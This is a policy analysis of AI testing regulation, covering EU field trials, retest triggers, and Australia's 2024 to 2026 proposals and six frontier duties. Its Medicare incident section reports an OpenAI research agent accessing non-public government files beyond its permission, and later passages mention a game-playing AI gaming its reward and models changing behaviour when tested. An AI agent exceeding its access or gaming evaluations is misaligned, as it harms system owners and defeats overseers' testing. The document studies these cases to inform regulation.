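The EU AI Act makes field trials optional for high-risk systems, but sets conditions for developers that run them before launch. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer must send the national authority a plan covering details such as the trial's aims, methods, location, participants and length. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except where national law doesn't allow tacit approval. A trial can last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by up to another six. Any ethical review that other laws require still applies.

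Automatic approval after thirty days without a response is weak supervision for a trial that could injure someone. A drafter could limit it to trials in which a person reviews every output and require explicit approval for the rest. This would delay the warehouse's trial, possibly for a long time if the authority has few staff, so the clause should also set a deadline for the authority to decide.

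Field trials are the most expensive of these options, and a small employer can rarely afford to run the comparison weeks or hire staff to analyse them. The European rule lets developers run trials in partnership with the organisations that will use the system, so they could share the cost. A supplier could run the full trial at three or four warehouses of different sizes. A customer whose site matches the stated conditions would then need only a short trial to check that its workers take their breaks and that a supervisor can overrule the tool in practice. This would give less certain results than a full local trial, but much better evidence than a score from the supplier's laboratory.

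### Events that trigger a retest

A successful trial is weak evidence of how well the tool will work after its supplier replaces the model. In the study by Wang and colleagues, scores through the API rose or fell by an average of 4.5 percentage points between two successive GPT versions. An update can therefore make the tool worse at a particular task even when the new model is better overall.

An annual test would catch this up to a year late. Australia's workplace safety law avoids the delay by naming events that require a review, and a testing clause can do the same. The events have to be ones that somebody will notice and that two people would recognise in the same way. "Significant change" fails on both counts, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources uses that phrase for the point at which an organisation should reassess a system's risks. For the logistics company, more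 definite triggers might be:

| Event | Office notices | Warehouse tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | Repeat the 59 drafts | Repeat the replay, then one supervised week |
| The people change | Test each new reviewer with planted errors | Test again if temporary staff exceed a fifth of the shift |
| The task changes | New test for anything but staff notices | New test for a new kind of job or floor plan |
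| The review changes | Full retest if anyone proposes to send notices unchecked | Full retest if supervisors lose the power to overrule |
| Something goes wrong | Retest after a notice reveals private information | Stop and retest after any serious injury linked to an allocation |

A trigger can also be a number. If the warehouse has accepted a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, it should expect about two failures a day. At that rate, it would have seven or more failures in a day by chance less than twice a year. If the rate rose to 1 in 100, almost every day would have at least seven. Retesting after any day with seven or more failures is therefore a low-effort rule that would rarely raise a false alarm and would quickly catch a large increase. It would be slow to catch a small increase, and it depends on workers reporting failures, which they may stop doing if nobody responds.

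How carefully reviewers check a system's output can change without any event to mark it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources names over-reliance on AI output as a key risk and notes that this risk may change as people become more familiar with a system. If the personnel officer corrects 1 notice in 20 in March and none in September, either the model has improved or she has stopped reading the notices. The records would look the same in both cases, but planting a few errors in the notices would show whether she still catches them.

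Some evidence links repeated testing during use to better results. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes a framework by Bhimani and colleagues for testing the outputs of language models in real healthcare use. Their measure of safety rose from 80% to 99% over three years. Models improved a great deal over a similar period, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the testing.

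The warehouse can't retest after a change it doesn't know about, so the requirement has to cover the supplier too. A clause could require suppliers to give 30 days' notice of a new model and to keep the old one available during that time. Urgent security fixes need an exception, because leaving a known vulnerability open for a month would be worse than briefly running an untested version. After such a fix, the warehouse could put a supervisor back in charge of allocations until the retest is complete.

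### A default test that an organisation can replace

All of these options require somebody to design a test, and many organisations have nobody who can. A regulator could instead publish a default test for each common use and let organisations replace it if they give written reasons. Australia's 2024 standard has a small version of this, in which organisations commit to regular audits or justify doing without them.

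The requirement could read, "An organisation runs the default test, or records before testing why another test gives better evidence about its own use." For software that allocates physical work, the default test might be to replay 1,495 cases across five kinds of shift, check the software against the regulator's list of hazards, and run a six-week trial on one shift.

The quality of the reasons then matters. "The default test would cost too much" should not be enough, because it is not about safety. "The default cases assume that people collect goods from shelves, but here robots bring the shelves to people" is a good reason, and it indicates what the replacement should cover. Someone outside the project should read the reasons before the test begins. A colleague could do this for the office notices, but for the warehouse it should be someone who can refuse the replacement, such as an independent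 assessor or the regulator.

A default helps with the objection, raised by participants in Singapore's pilot, that tailored results cannot be compared. Most organisations would probably run the default because it is less work, and their results would use the same measures. Those that replace it could still run a small common part, perhaps 299 of the standard cases, so that buyers have one figure to compare. Buyers would still need to know the operating conditions. A common test can put two systems in the wrong order if one score comes from the API and the customer uses the chat product, as the reversed rankings of the two Claude models show.

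A default also makes self-serving criteria easier to spot, because a company has to explain any departure from it. If the default limit is 10 heavy lifts an hour and a company chooses 12, a safety representative or an inspector can read its reasons for the difference in a few minutes.

The approach has two serious weaknesses. The first is that suppliers will tune their products to a published test, and the questions may end up in the models' training data. The regulator would have to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly, which takes money and staff every year. The second is that a default can become the most that anyone does. If a company knows that its warehouse handles chemicals and that the default cases don't cover them, passing the default test should not be enough. The clause should therefore require, and not only allow, an organisation to add a test for any serious hazard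 it knows the default leaves out.

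## Australia from 2024 to 2026: binding rules proposed, dropped and revived

Australia's federal government proposed a binding testing requirement in September 2024, dropped it in December 2025 and announced a narrower one in November 2026. It has not yet introduced a bill for the new version, so the requirement has no legal force.

### The 2024 proposal

The government released its proposals paper for mandatory guardrails alongside the Voluntary AI Safety Standard. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2024) gave the public four weeks to comment, until 4 October. Ed Husic, then industry minister, said the government was acting because "Australians want stronger protections on AI".

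The paper proposed ten guardrails for developers and deployers of high-risk AI. The fourth required them to test models and systems to evaluate their performance, and to monitor systems once they were in use. The tenth required a conformity assessment, a formal check that the organisation has met the guardrails, followed by a certificate. The developer, an outside body or a regulator could carry out the assessment. The tenth voluntary guardrail is instead about engaging stakeholders.

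A compulsory assessment would have provided a stronger check on results than the voluntary standard does, but the check would have been weak wherever developers assessed themselves. The paper also didn't set pass marks or a required amount of testing, so its proposal, like the voluntary standard, was mostly a management-based rule.

AI could count as high-risk in two ways. The first depended on its use. The paper proposed weighing the possible harm to:

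- people's rights;
- their physical or mental health or safety;
- their legal position, or something of similar importance to them;
- groups of people, including cultural groups;
- the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law.

The severity and extent of the harm also counted. The second way covered advanced general-purpose models whatever their use, because nobody can foresee everything people will do with them.

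A hospital's rostering tool would probably have counted as high-risk because of its use, since a bad roster can exhaust a nurse and cut her pay. A restaurant's booking chatbot probably would not, although the developer of the model behind it might have had duties of its own. Harder cases would have required judgement, such as how severe the harm is if a tool schedules one short break a month. The paper asked the public whether a fixed list of uses would work better than principles. With a list, the hospital would not have had to argue about severity, but the list would have missed any dangerous use that the drafters hadn't thought of.

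### Why the government dropped it

After the May 2025 election, Husic lost his cabinet post in a contest between Labor Party factions that was unrelated to AI. Tim Ayres replaced him.

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing work on the guardrails. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade and worried that poorly designed rules would put that gain at risk. It wanted the government to look for gaps in existing laws first, and to write AI-specific rules only where those laws could not deal with a harm and no technology-neutral rule would work.

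Searching existing law for gaps is sensible up to a point, because a second law for rostering tools adds little if workplace safety law already makes the hospital responsible for exhausted nurses. But the search can easily miss the problem with testing, because existing law can cover the harm without specifying how many rosters the hospital should check or how many bad ones are too many.

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. Johnson (2025) reported both that Labor had "dumped" the guardrails and that it was "pausing" work on them. "Pausing" is the softer word, but in either case there was no bill. Johnson thought the government had given business what it wanted while partly meeting union demands to put workers at the centre of the AI rollout.

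The plan's stated reasons resemble the Commission's. *Keep Australians safe*, the safety chapter of the plan by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, states that existing laws "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. These laws are largely technology-neutral, and the regulators that enforce them know their industries. The chapter also lists current work on particular problems, including medical software, deepfakes and privacy, and promises that the government "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation is needed.

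#### The AI Safety Institute

The plan's main new body for testing was the Australian AI Safety Institute, which Ayres and Charlton had announced a week earlier, on 25 November (*Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*). Press reports put its funding at about A$30 million.

The Institute's job is to monitor and test new AI capabilities, advise regulators and share what it learns. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources separates "upstream" risks, which come from a model's abilities and how its developer built it, from "downstream" harms to people when somebody uses it. The Institute studies both, but the plan leaves particular uses to existing regulators, so a safety inspector, for example, would still handle questions about a roster.

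This division makes sense, since few safety inspectors could evaluate a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). But the plan's chapter on safety gives the Institute no power to demand a model for testing, so its access to unreleased models would depend on developers' cooperation.

The Institute was also slow to start. Fraser (2026) described the appointment of its general manager as "recent" on 22 July 2026, eight months after the announcement. Ministers Rowland, Wells and colleagues wrote in *AI Consumer safety priorities* that the Institute had started testing frontier systems by then, but they did not name the systems or give any results.

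### The standards announced in July 2026

On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a set of mandatory Australian Standards for AI. *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, calls the speech a significant shift. In one sense it was, because the government was promising a new law seven months after deciding to rely on existing law.

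The shift had little to do with testing, however. *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, describes the standards as mostly governing large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full share of their connection costs and use water efficiently. Artists and journalists would also keep control over whether AI companies could train on their work. The document lists safety among the requirements for which the government would streamline compliance checks. The ministers expected to legislate early in 2027.

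A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department began work the same day. Greens senator David Shoebridge told SBS that it would have no statutory powers and would not deliver "the protections Australians have been asking for". Opposition Leader Angus Taylor objected that it would add bureaucracy and slow the adoption of AI.

Five days later Rowland and colleagues published the government's AI safety priorities. These include a "Digital Duty of Care", which would require AI companies to design for safety and deal with potential harm in advance, and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. The government would pursue workplace AI safety through a forum with unions and employers. Fraser welcomed the renewed energy but was less happy with the messaging about priorities. Baker McKenzie notes that parliament appointed a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on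 20 August.

### The Medicare portal incident

On 18 June, before any of these announcements, an AI agent from OpenAI gained unauthorised access to a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines and reached both public and non-public files. It also accessed three other government systems that month, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

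OpenAI found out about the Medicare portal access in August and told the government in September, in an email to a generic public inbox. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) dates the email to 10 September, twelve weeks after the access. Albanese told the public two weeks later, on 24 September (*Press conference*, 2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government too.

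The direct damage seems to have been small. Albanese said the agent obtained no personal details, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data consisted of totals that the government has since published. OpenAI called the incident unintentional. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to the parliamentary committee in October and described new internal safeguards, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

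EconoTimes describes the agent as a research model, so a testing requirement that applies when a developer releases a product would not have covered it. The conformity assessment proposed in 2024 was mainly meant to check systems before they went on the market, so it might well have missed this model too.

### What the rapid review recommends

In September the government commissioned a rapid review from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), which worked with several other agencies. One of them was Services Australia, which runs the portal and so helped review its own response. The government published the 18 recommendations on 10 November, accepted them all and released the full report later.

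PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* has a section on reporting obligations but none on testing AI models. Recommendation 3 is for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" of both misaligned behaviour (an AI system pursuing something its developer did not intend) and cyber incidents caused by AI agents. Recommendation 4 is to explore ways to support timely reporting of incidents and near misses. One option, quoted by Bot Mutiny, is legal protection for those who report them, modelled on existing limits on how the government may use what companies tell it about cyber attacks.

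Reports of near misses would be especially useful to testers. If a developer reports that an agent tried to enter a restricted site and failed, other developers can turn that attempt into a test case. Few companies will volunteer such reports if they expect to be fined for them.

The two recommendations on cooperation come closest to addressing testing. The first is that officials seek technical collaboration with frontier developers and explore staff exchanges, through which they could learn how the companies run their own tests. The second is that the government keep encouraging those companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, so that it has more leverage over them.

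Recommendation 8 could affect testing more than either of these. It asks officials to consider changes to criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model engages in harmful conduct if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm", as quoted in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A developer accused of this would want to show a court what it had tested, and when. The developer would have to guess beforehand how much testing was enough, as with "reasonably practicable" in workplace safety law.

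PM&C found that government agencies had designed and tested their incident processes for malicious cyber activity, and that these processes did not suit this new kind of incident. The tests may have been good, but they covered different conditions.

### The six duties of November 2026

Also on 10 November, Albanese announced a new AI safety regulator and six duties for frontier AI companies, which the government defines as developers of the most technologically advanced models. The companies would have to:

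1. maintain security controls across all stages of development and deployment;
2. identify and manage serious risks from their models;
3. rapidly notify the government of incidents;
4. allow independent evaluation of their models;
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
6. respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

These duties would join the data centre and copyright rules in the planned AI standards law.

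#### Who evaluates the models, and against what

The fourth duty is the testing requirement. Most of the six practical questions about it have no answer yet:

| Question | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| Who tests? | The AI Safety Institute, according to officials |
| What do they test? | Frontier models, perhaps including ones that never leave the developer's laboratory |
| Against which acceptance criterion? | Undecided |
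| How much testing is enough? | Undecided |
| When do they repeat it? | Undecided |
| Who checks the result? | The regulator would enforce the duty, but its role in reviewing results is undecided |

The answer to the first question is better than in most of the voluntary frameworks, because a government institute has no product to sell.

However, the fourth duty only requires a developer to *allow* an evaluation, not to act on the results. If the Institute found that a model often ignored instructions to stay out of restricted systems, the developer would already have met this duty by giving the testers access. Whether it must then fix the model or delay its release would depend on what the second duty means by managing a serious risk. The bill could link the two duties by requiring the developer to respond in writing to each serious finding before it uses or releases the model.

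The timing of the evaluation matters as much, because an evaluation just before release comes too late to prevent an incident during research. The first duty covers every stage of development, and the bill could time the evaluation the same way, so that an agent is tested before it is first used on the open internet.

Even an early evaluation can miss rare behaviour. If an agent enters a restricted system in 1 of every 100,000 research tasks, the Institute would need to run about 300,000 independent tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once, by the calculation used earlier for clean trials. A developer whose agents do a million such tasks a month would expect about ten of these events each month. The Institute could improve its odds by testing the situations most likely to cause trouble, such as tasks where the answer is behind a login page, but it can't think of all of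 them. The developer's own monitoring therefore has to catch some of what the tests miss.

#### How fast is "rapidly"?

The third duty has no deadline yet, and when the deadline starts to run may matter more than how long it is. If companies had to report incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, the government would have learned of the June incident only in August, because OpenAI didn't know about it for weeks. Such a limit could even give companies a reason not to look for incidents, unless the first duty also requires them to monitor their agents.

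It is also unclear what counts as an incident. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) describes the duty as covering cybersecurity incidents, while Recommendation 3 is broader. A regulator would probably want to hear about an agent that deleted a customer's files while tidying a folder, even though no security breach occurred.

### What supporters and critics said

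An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would work with the government on the legislation. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thought the standards would improve security at a time of great need. But she said the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, and that copyright licensing was the main barrier to training models in Australia.

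Arabia is right that a country where companies train models has more influence over them, and the rapid review's second recommendation rests on the same idea. But "only" goes too far, because Australia could make evaluation a condition of selling a model to Australian customers, wherever the developer trained it. That would work less well for a research model that nobody sells, like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

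The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would do the testing. Its chief executive, Prins Ralson, told Information Age that laws work only when capable people put them into practice, and asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The society wants the government to set capability requirements for independent testers. New York's trouble enforcing its hiring law without AI expertise supports his point. The Institute has a harder job than reading published audits, and would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies it evaluates.

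AI researcher Toby Walsh doubted that fines would work. He told the Guardian, in remarks quoted by Bot Mutiny, that the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". He wants the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable. The government has promised "significant" penalties without giving an amount, so it is too early to say whether he is right about them. Keeping a model off the Australian market until its developer allows an evaluation would cost a large company far more than most fines, but the government has not said that the regulator will have this power.

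When reporters asked Albanese whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws, he did not answer directly. The late notice looks like a breach of the third duty, on any ordinary meaning of "rapidly". Whether the access breached the first duty is harder to judge until somebody specifies which security controls that duty requires.

### What is law and what is not

Some coverage wrongly suggests that the legislation has already passed. The second headline of Mills's *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (2026) begins "Australia Legislates", but according to the article, legislation is expected in early 2027. In another article, So first reports that the government "has established" the regulator, but then describes the powers it would have. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) correctly reports that the regulator "will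 be established under legislation".

| Status in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Law | Existing safety, consumer, privacy and other laws, which apply to AI along with everything else |
| Law, starting on 10 December 2026 | New privacy rules from a 2024 Act |
| Operating without a new law | The AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI and the voluntary guidance |
| Announced | The regulator, the six duties and significant penalties |
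| Under consideration | A reporting deadline, protection for disclosures and the "failure to prevent" offence |
| Undecided | The content of the evaluations, the size of the penalties and the exact date of the bill |
| Dropped | The ten mandatory guardrails of 2024 |

The privacy rules are the closest to taking effect. They require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use computer programs to make certain decisions about people. An organisation could comply without running any tests.

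Accepting the review's recommendations did not change the law either. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that they create no new duty and set no reporting rule or start date. The government can fully carry out a recommendation to "consider" mandatory reporting and still decide not to require it. The parliamentary committee was due to report by 30 November, and the government has promised more consultation, so the duties may change before they reach a bill.

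### Who would have to test

The 2024 and 2026 proposals overlap in one place, the most capable general-purpose models. Elsewhere they reach different organisations:

| Organisation | 2024 guardrails | 2026 duties |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a frontier model | Covered | Covered |
| Supplier of a hospital rostering tool | Probably covered, because of the risk to health | Not covered |
| Hospital that uses the tool | Probably covered, as a deployer | Not covered |
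| Warehouse that allocates jobs with AI | Probably covered, for the same reason | Not covered |
| Restaurant with a booking chatbot | Probably not covered | Not covered |

The government has therefore revived the 2024 proposal's rules for powerful models but not its rules for risky uses. The new duties go further in one respect, because the security controls apply throughout development rather than mainly when a product reaches the market.

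It makes sense to start with the developers, because a hospital can't inspect a frontier model or stop an agent in an overseas laboratory from getting into a government website. There are also few enough frontier developers for one institute to evaluate their models. The 2024 guardrails, by contrast, could have applied to thousands of employers, and Australia may not have had enough qualified assessors for them all.

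But the hospital would still have to test its own rostering tool, however well the underlying model did in the Institute's evaluation. And if the tool runs on a small scheduling program instead of a frontier model, none of the six duties applies to anyone involved.

The legal pressure on the hospital and the warehouse to test still comes from workplace safety law, and will also come from the New South Wales Act once its new duties start. The federal government's July priorities add talks with unions and employers, which could produce a code of practice that sets out specific tests.

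## What leads regulators to require stricter or more specific testing

Australia's six proposed duties would make testing stricter for frontier developers without telling anyone which test to run. A rule becomes stricter when it is binding, when someone enforces it and when an outsider checks the result. It becomes more specific when it names a test, a pass mark or an amount of testing. Governments can do either one alone:

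| Rule or promise | How strict | How specific |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' 2023 commitments to the White House | No penalty, and nobody checks | Names risks to test for, but no amount or pass mark |
| Singapore's Starter Kit | Voluntary | Suggests benchmarks and numbers of prompts |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Binding, with fines of up to $1 million | Each large developer writes its own safety framework |
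| New York's Local Law 144 | Binding, with an independent auditor but weak enforcement | Fixes the calculation, but no pass mark |

A tester would learn much more from Singapore's voluntary kit than from California's binding law.

### Why so many rules require a process

Coglianese and Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* that the best type of rule depends on how much it costs the government to measure results and how similar the regulated firms are, both now and as their technology changes.

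| | Firms are alike and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Prescriptive or performance-based | Performance-based |
| Results are costly to measure | Prescriptive | Management-based |

In the 1990s, US inspectors who poked and sniffed carcasses could not detect microbes, and food plants worked in very different ways. Regulators therefore told each plant to find the points where it could stop contamination, set a limit for each point and keep records. Australia's guardrail 4 takes a similar approach with acceptance criteria. Coglianese and Crum cite research linking planning rules to fewer foodborne illnesses and less toxic air pollution, so a rule without a fixed test can still reduce harm.

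The theory fits several of the AI cases. Every employer that screens applicants selects some and rejects others, so New York could write one formula for all of them. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency could specify what a log test should check because most government systems keep similar logs. Chatbots and rostering tools vary much more, and the guidance on them mostly requires a process.

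The New South Wales law on digital work systems fits less well. Hospitals already record every shift, so an inspector could easily measure the rest between shifts, and parliament could have set a minimum. Instead, it told employers to consider "excessive" workloads. Parliament could have set different limits for different industries, since a single limit for nurses, couriers and miners might have been too strict for some and too lax for others.

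Coglianese and Lazer also assume that governments want the best outcome for society. Their theory is therefore more useful for identifying a good choice than for explaining why a particular government made a bad one.

#### Would better measurement change the choice?

For a narrow tool, such as one that produces hospital rosters, a regulator could probably set a maximum rate of unsafe rosters and let each hospital decide how to stay below it, if inspectors could check rosters reliably and at low cost.

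Specific tests are harder to set for general-purpose models, because a good test for one risk covers only that risk, and users keep finding new uses. A single pass mark also encourages companies to improve their score and neglect everything else. In *AI Safety Forum*, a 2026 speech, Australia's assistant technology minister, Charlton, described a similar problem with an AI that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing game in 2016. The AI earned points for hitting targets, so it drove in circles, crashed into other boats and outscored every human without finishing the race.

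Charlton also noted early signs of "situational awareness" in frontier models. If a model can tell that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, even a precise score may not show how it behaves in use.

A general duty to manage risk could still include a few fixed tests. Coglianese and Crum suggest that a rule might require chatbots to give details of a crisis hotline to anyone who asks how to harm themselves. An inspector could test that in an afternoon, and the developer would still be responsible for risks that nobody has listed yet.

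### When guidance is not enough

*Management-Based Regulation* also includes a simple model of when a company will plan even though the law doesn't require it, and the same reasoning applies to testing. A company will test voluntarily if the amount it expects to gain by acting on the results, $E(M)$, is larger than the cost of the test, $C_p$.

Suppose a test of a rostering tool costs a hospital $20,000 and has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a fault. Fixing the fault would save the hospital $100,000. The expected gain is $10,000, so the hospital skips the test. A law changes this decision only if the expected penalty for not testing, $P_1$, covers the difference:

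$$P_1 > C_p - E(M) = \$10{,}000$$

A $50,000 fine is too small if the hospital has a 1 in 10 chance of being caught, because the expected penalty is $5,000. If the chance is 1 in 4, the expected penalty is $12,500, and the hospital should test. This is why New York's daily fines matter little while the city rarely investigates.

A hospital that finds a fault will fix it if the fix saves money. But if the fault only exhausts nurses and the fix costs money, the law also has to require the hospital to act on the result. New York's law does not require this, and neither does Australia's proposed duty to allow evaluations, at least on its own.

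The model explains why a stricter rule may be necessary. Whether a government introduces one also depends on politics.

### Visible incidents

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studies "focusing events", which are sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal that harm is possible. The harm is concentrated in a place or a group of people, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, gives the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill as an example. The spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But school shootings in the United States seldom change policy despite attracting enormous attention, partly because rival groups fill the debate with their own accounts of the problem.

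An AI agent's unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare statistics portal fits the definition fairly well, though officials received OpenAI's email two weeks before the public learned of the incident. The binding standards the government announced in July were mostly about data centres. The duty to allow independent evaluation of models came in November, less than seven weeks after the public learned of the incident. This is reasonable evidence that the incident led to the testing duty.

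The incident can't explain the whole change of policy, because the prime minister gave his July speech before OpenAI had told the government anything. The 2024 proposal for mandatory guardrails also came before the incident.

DeLeo and colleagues report that single events tend not to lead to new policy, which more often follows accumulated experience. The Medicare case may likewise have mattered partly because it wasn't the only one. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) mentions "a string of hacking incidents" involving leading AI companies.

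Even a deadly accident does not always lead regulators to write a specific rule. In 1984 an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people. *Management-Based Regulation* recounts that US regulators responded in 1992 with a binding rule that required each plant to analyse its own hazards and write its own procedures.

### Promises that companies did not keep, or did not show they had kept

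A government might also turn to law after voluntary measures fail. The criminologist John Braithwaite and the legal scholar Ian Ayres developed this idea into an "enforcement pyramid". The base consists of cheap, gentle measures such as advice, which regulators use most, and the top consists of severe ones such as closing a business. In *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite says regulators should try the lower measures "until they fail". Companies are more willing to cooperate with gentle measures if they know that the regulator can impose more severe ones.

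Voluntary AI frameworks lack the pyramid's upper levels. If a company ignores an agency's recommendation to test, the agency can only repeat the recommendation. The pyramid is mainly advice on enforcement, though, so it is a weak basis for predicting when a parliament will pass a law.

#### The White House and Seoul commitments

Frontier developers' promises are some evidence of how far voluntary testing goes. In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. The first commitment was to red-team their models internally and externally for risks including weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect.

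In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes/no indicators. They looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple did worst with 13%. The average for red teaming was 35%. The results for individual promises about testing and reporting were very uneven:

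| Promise | Companies with enough public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| External red teaming | 8 |
| Internal red teaming | 7 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red teaming of all the listed risks | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

Companies have a commercial reason to describe what their models can do, and all 16 did. Far fewer published their safety evaluations, where a bad result could drive customers away.

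A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the company may have tested in private. The companies promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. A lack of public evidence also makes it hard to tell how many New York employers broke the hiring law.

The two researchers also initially disagreed on 24% of the scores, partly because promises such as "protecting children" do not say what would count as keeping them. Some promises were relevant to only some of the companies. Labelling AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, 92%, but many companies got full marks because they made no models that generate audio or images. This is what Coglianese and Lazer's theory would predict when very different firms have to meet the same requirement.

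Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the most advanced developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. That could mean membership helps, but the forum's members also have the most frontier models to test and the most staff to write about them.

In May 2024, 16 companies signed further commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included Chinese, Korean and French developers and several companies that had signed the White House commitments. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The Seoul commitments were more specific than the White House ones, but each company could choose its own thresholds.

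#### California's SB 53

California made part of this voluntary system binding with SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires a large frontier developer to write and publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish the results of its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part (Mayer Brown, 2025).

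The law makes testing stricter, because the state attorney general can seek a fine if a developer ignores its own framework. But it hardly makes testing more specific, since a developer that used no outside evaluators can say so and still comply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that developers would meet the disclosure duty if they already publish the required information in their "system cards", the reports that accompany new models. The main change for the best-scoring companies is therefore that they can no longer stop publishing this information.

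AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy, dates the bill to January 2025, seven months before Wang and colleagues published their scores, so their study did not prompt legislators to introduce it. Legislators may well have shared the general view that voluntary promises were inadequate.

Australia is a clearer example of a government proposing a binding rule after a voluntary practice fell short. OpenAI had no specific duty to report what its agent did, and its voluntary notice came late. The government then proposed a duty to report incidents rapidly. Yet in December 2025 the same government dropped its mandatory guardrails, although a survey had recently found that most organisations were not following responsible AI practices. New York doesn't fit the pattern either, because its council required an audit without first trying a voluntary approach.

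### Technical capacity in government

A government that cannot test a model will find it hard to write a good test or judge the results. Australia built some of this capacity before it announced the duty to allow evaluations. Charlton said the AI Safety Institute had recruited people from Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, and was testing frontier models in its first month. In May 2026 Australia signed agreements with its counterparts in Britain and Canada that gave the Institute access to shared testing methods.

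This expertise is neither necessary nor sufficient for a strict rule. New York had almost none of it when it imposed the most specific test of the five approaches. NIST has had plenty but still publishes voluntary guidance, because Congress has not given it the job of regulating AI.

Funding may affect whether a rule works. Fraser thinks the Australian Institute's budget of A$29.9 million over four years is too small for everything the government expects of it. An underfunded institute could satisfy a legal requirement for independent evaluation by running a few easy tests.

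### Unions and the public

Union pressure could explain the New South Wales law, which gives union officials a right to assistance when they inspect a digital work system. This gives unions more power to check employers, but the law does not name any test. According to the California Assembly, organised labour also supported SB 53, alongside civil society and AI safety groups.

Public pressure explains Australia's July standards better than it explains the later duty to allow testing. Australian ministers often refer to public opinion. In November, Albanese called "social licence" for AI "absolutely critical", and Charlton had already said that a shortage of trust was the greatest threat to Australia's success with AI. But the local backlash that The Straits Times describes is largely about copyright and data centres' environmental footprint, the subjects that dominated the July standards.

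The Australian minister who proposed AI guardrails in 2024 said Australians wanted stronger protections, but the government dropped the proposal the next year.

### Companies that want rules, and the charge of capture

A company that already tests its models may want a law that makes its rivals test too, since skipping tests saves them money and time. It may also prefer one predictable rule to several different ones. Anthropic, which already published safety evaluations, supported SB 53. But company support isn't essential, since the New South Wales parliament passed the state's law, with amendments, although business groups opposed it.

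Industry support doesn't always lead to stricter testing requirements. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed his earlier call for a slowdown, but no federal law establishes the measures he proposed.

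Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Main difference |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
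| SAFE AI Act (a draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for some unintended actions of their models |

Each would be stricter than SB 53 because a regulator could stop a model, not just fine its developer. How specific they would be presumably depends on the evaluations the regulator writes.

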